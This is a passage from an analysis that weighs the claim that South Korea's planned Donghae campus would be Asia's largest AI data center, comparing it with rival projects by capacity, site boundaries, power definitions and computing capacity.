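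Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW running and should reach 351 MW in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The internet company Alibaba has about 169 MW at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

Many companies have data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Together, these data centers had several hundred megawatts of capacity running by 2025 and several gigawatts planned. One of the larger campuses is in Kulai, where the Malaysian company YTL planned about 500 MW.

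The last rival is in South Korea itself. In February 2025, the investor group Stock Farm Road proposed a data center of up to 3 GW in the southwestern province of South Jeolla, according to KED Global's *AI data center with up to 3 gigawatts of power envisioned* (2025). The group's founders are Brian Koo, a grandson of LG's founder, and the investor Amin Badr-El-Din. They planned to start building within months and finish in 2028. The project is not part of the June 2026 national plan.

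In the table, figures marked "IT" are estimates of IT load. The others come from announcements or press reports that don't clearly define them.

| Project | Planned | Under construction | Running | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donghae, South Korea | 2.4 GW | 100 MW | None | 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028; 1.2 GW in 2029 | 장 |
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 1 GW IT | None confirmed | 1 GW in early 2028 | Converge Digest; Epoch AI |
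| Jamnagar, India | 3 GW | 120 MW, plus 168 MW agreed for Meta | None confirmed | End of 2026; mid-2028 for Meta | Bloomberg; Business Today; The Pioneer |
| Visakhapatnam, India | 1 GW at first | Unclear | None confirmed | In stages over five years | Google's announcement |
| VNET, Ulanqab, China | 700 MW IT | About 480 MW IT | 221 MW IT | Second half of 2027 or soon after | Epoch AI |
| Huawei, Horinger, China | 351 MW IT | About 180 MW IT | 170 MW IT | Early 2028 | Epoch AI |
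| Alibaba, Zhangbei, China | Unclear | Unclear | 169 MW IT | Already running | Epoch AI |
| YTL, Johor, Malaysia | 500 MW | Unclear | Part of the campus | Unclear | YTL's plan |
| South Jeolla, South Korea | Up to 3 GW | None confirmed | None confirmed | 2028, as of early 2025 | KED Global |

### Running, under construction or announced?

The answer changes with what counts as capacity.

| What counts | Asia without the Gulf | Asia with the Gulf |
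|---|---|---|
| Running capacity | Fails | Fails |
| Buildings under construction | Fails | Fails |
| All of a phase that has started | Probably holds, if the phase counts as one site | Cannot be decided |
| Full announced plan at one site | Cannot be decided | Fails |
| Announced plans across several sites | Fails | Fails |

Donghae has no running capacity, so even the Yongin center near Seoul, with 64 MW of IT load, is larger by that measure. It is harder to say which center in Asia is the largest. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the organization's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. A large Chinese campus could be missing from it.

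Donghae will be fairly small when its first building opens. If the other projects keep to their schedules, Abu Dhabi, Ulanqab, Horinger, Jamnagar and Zhangbei will each have more capacity in mid-2028 than GS's first 100 MW.

Donghae is also not the biggest when buildings under construction are counted. VNET alone is building nearly five times as much capacity in Ulanqab as GS is in Donghae. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT load are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and an error of that size would not put Donghae ahead.

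GS's claim is strongest if the whole 1.2 GW first phase counts as under construction, as the company and the province say it is. Even if that figure is grid power, the roughly 920 MW left for computing would be well above the 700 MW projected for Ulanqab. Google's first gigawatt in Visakhapatnam would be close, but it is divided among three sites.

The comparison with Abu Dhabi is closer. Stargate UAE should have 1,000 MW of IT load. Donghae would have 920 MW if GS is counting grid power, or 1,200 MW if it is counting IT load. GS hasn't published which one it is counting, so it's unclear which site would be larger.

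Counting a whole phase is generous to GS, though, because most of it has no building permit and no customer has publicly committed to any of it. Stargate UAE, by contrast, already has OpenAI as its user.

Whether the full 2.4 GW campus would be Asia's biggest depends on which rival announcements count. Both 3 GW proposals are larger on paper, but the Jamnagar total comes from a press report nearly two years old, and the South Jeolla project is missing from the national plan. It would be reasonable to leave them out until Reliance and Stock Farm Road provide firmer evidence.

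But the same standard would exclude most of Donghae's planned capacity, since GS has not identified a site for 1.7 GW of it. Donghae ranks as Asia's largest only if GS's plans are counted in full and its rivals' plans are left out. A fair comparison would either count every announcement, which puts Donghae behind the 3 GW proposals, or count only capacity with permits and construction, which leaves it at 100 MW.

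### One site or several?

The word "single" in 장's article favors GS over SK, but it could also weaken GS's claim. Most people would call the project one campus if the "additional land" and the second phase are next to the Bukpyeong plot. If they are several kilometers away, the Bukpyeong site would count alone, with 700 MW, the same as the projection for Ulanqab. Its IT load would be smaller than Ulanqab's if GS's figure is grid power.

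Abu Dhabi has no such problem, because its 5 GW is on one continuous campus.

If separate sites count together, Donghae has much larger competitors. SK's plan for South Korea is more than six times as large. VNET plans 10 GW across three clusters by 2036, an average of 3.3 GW each, so even one cluster could exceed Donghae. The combined plans of all the companies in Johor would also be larger.

A company could claim the largest planned campus in Asia just by announcing more buildings. Epoch AI mentions a report that Huawei's Horinger campus could eventually have as many as 50. The five buildings in Epoch AI's projection average 70 MW each, so 50 like them would total 3.5 GW. Huawei has not confirmed that expansion, and some of the existing buildings don't appear to be designed for AI.

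### Megawatts of what?

Differences in how companies count power could reverse the order of Donghae and the 3 GW proposals. Suppose GS's 2.4 GW is IT load and a rival's 3 GW is grid power. With a PUE of 1.3, the rival would have:

3 GW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.3 GW of IT load

Donghae would then be slightly larger. The two would be equal at a PUE of 1.25. If both figures measure the same thing, the rival is 25% larger.

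The definition matters even more for Donghae's global rank. At 2.4 GW of IT load, the finished campus would surpass the largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's 2.263 GW Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. At 1.85 GW, it would come third, between the Anthropic–Amazon campus in Indiana and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico.

The project's estimated cost is weak evidence that GS is counting IT load. GS estimates about $37 million per megawatt, including chips, while Epoch AI estimates about $38 million per megawatt of IT load for Abu Dhabi and each of the three Chinese campuses. But Epoch AI's figures are modeled, and GS's prices may differ, so the match doesn't outweigh the evidence that GS is counting grid power.

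Donghae's full plan would not be bigger than Abu Dhabi's under any definition. Even if GS's figure is IT load and Abu Dhabi's is grid power, Donghae would have more power for computers only if Abu Dhabi's PUE were above 2.08. Epoch AI normally assumes a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 at peak.

Power is also an imperfect measure of computing. Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of work. The results vary enormously for the same power:

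| Campus | H100-equivalents | IT load | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, when complete | 2,021,000 | 1,000 MW | 2,020 |
| VNET, Ulanqab, now | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Huawei, Horinger, now | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei, now | 32,000 | 169 MW | 190 |

Huawei and Alibaba have almost the same power, but Huawei has two and a half times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba uses H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls, while Huawei uses its own Ascend chips.

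Ranking by computing capacity could help Donghae, because South Korean companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. If the first building had 77 MW of IT load and chips as efficient as those in the Abu Dhabi projection, it would provide about 156,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the whole Ulanqab campus has now, with about a third of the power. But Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to have 388,000 by late 2027, before GS's first building opens. No chips have been chosen for Donghae, so its rank by computing capacity would be a guess.

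### Does Asia include the Gulf?

Geographers normally put the UAE in Asia, and the United Nations classifies it as part of Western Asia. The data center industry often uses different regions. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, for example, groups the Middle East with Europe and Africa and counts Asia-Pacific separately.

The presidential office may have meant Asia-Pacific, since the government's stated aim is to become that region's largest AI hub. Companies that want computing close to users in Japan or South Korea also have a practical reason to compare Donghae with Johor before Abu Dhabi. But the office said only "Asia", which readers could reasonably take to include the Gulf. If the Gulf is included, the claim is wrong for the full plans.

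BloombergNEF's figures also show why Donghae looks so large within Asia-Pacific. It counted 3.2 GW of data centers under construction across the region, at 283 sites, an average of 11 MW each. GS's first phase alone would equal more than a third of that total, though the 100 MW that GS has started would equal about 3%.

### Could Donghae hold the title in 2030?

GS would have to keep its lead over new projects for several years. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Most of that growth was in the United States, and it may slow. At that rate, the record would nearly quadruple between the Donghae groundbreaking and the opening of the first building.

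Asian rivals can also expand while GS is building. VNET took about a year to bring each of its first Ulanqab buildings from cleared land to operation, although the later ones are taking about two years. Reliance's agreement with Meta includes an option to add capacity at Jamnagar.

Being Asia's biggest data center matters less to potential tenants than price and timing. When Stock Farm Road proposed its 3 GW project, Jingwen Ong of the research firm DC Byte saw an opportunity for the site if the developers could build it cheaply and on time. KED Global noted that the project would compete with Malaysia, Thailand and India, where land and labor cost less. Donghae faces the same competition. A company that needs several hundred megawatts in 2028 can't use the 2.3 GW that GS plans to add after its first building.
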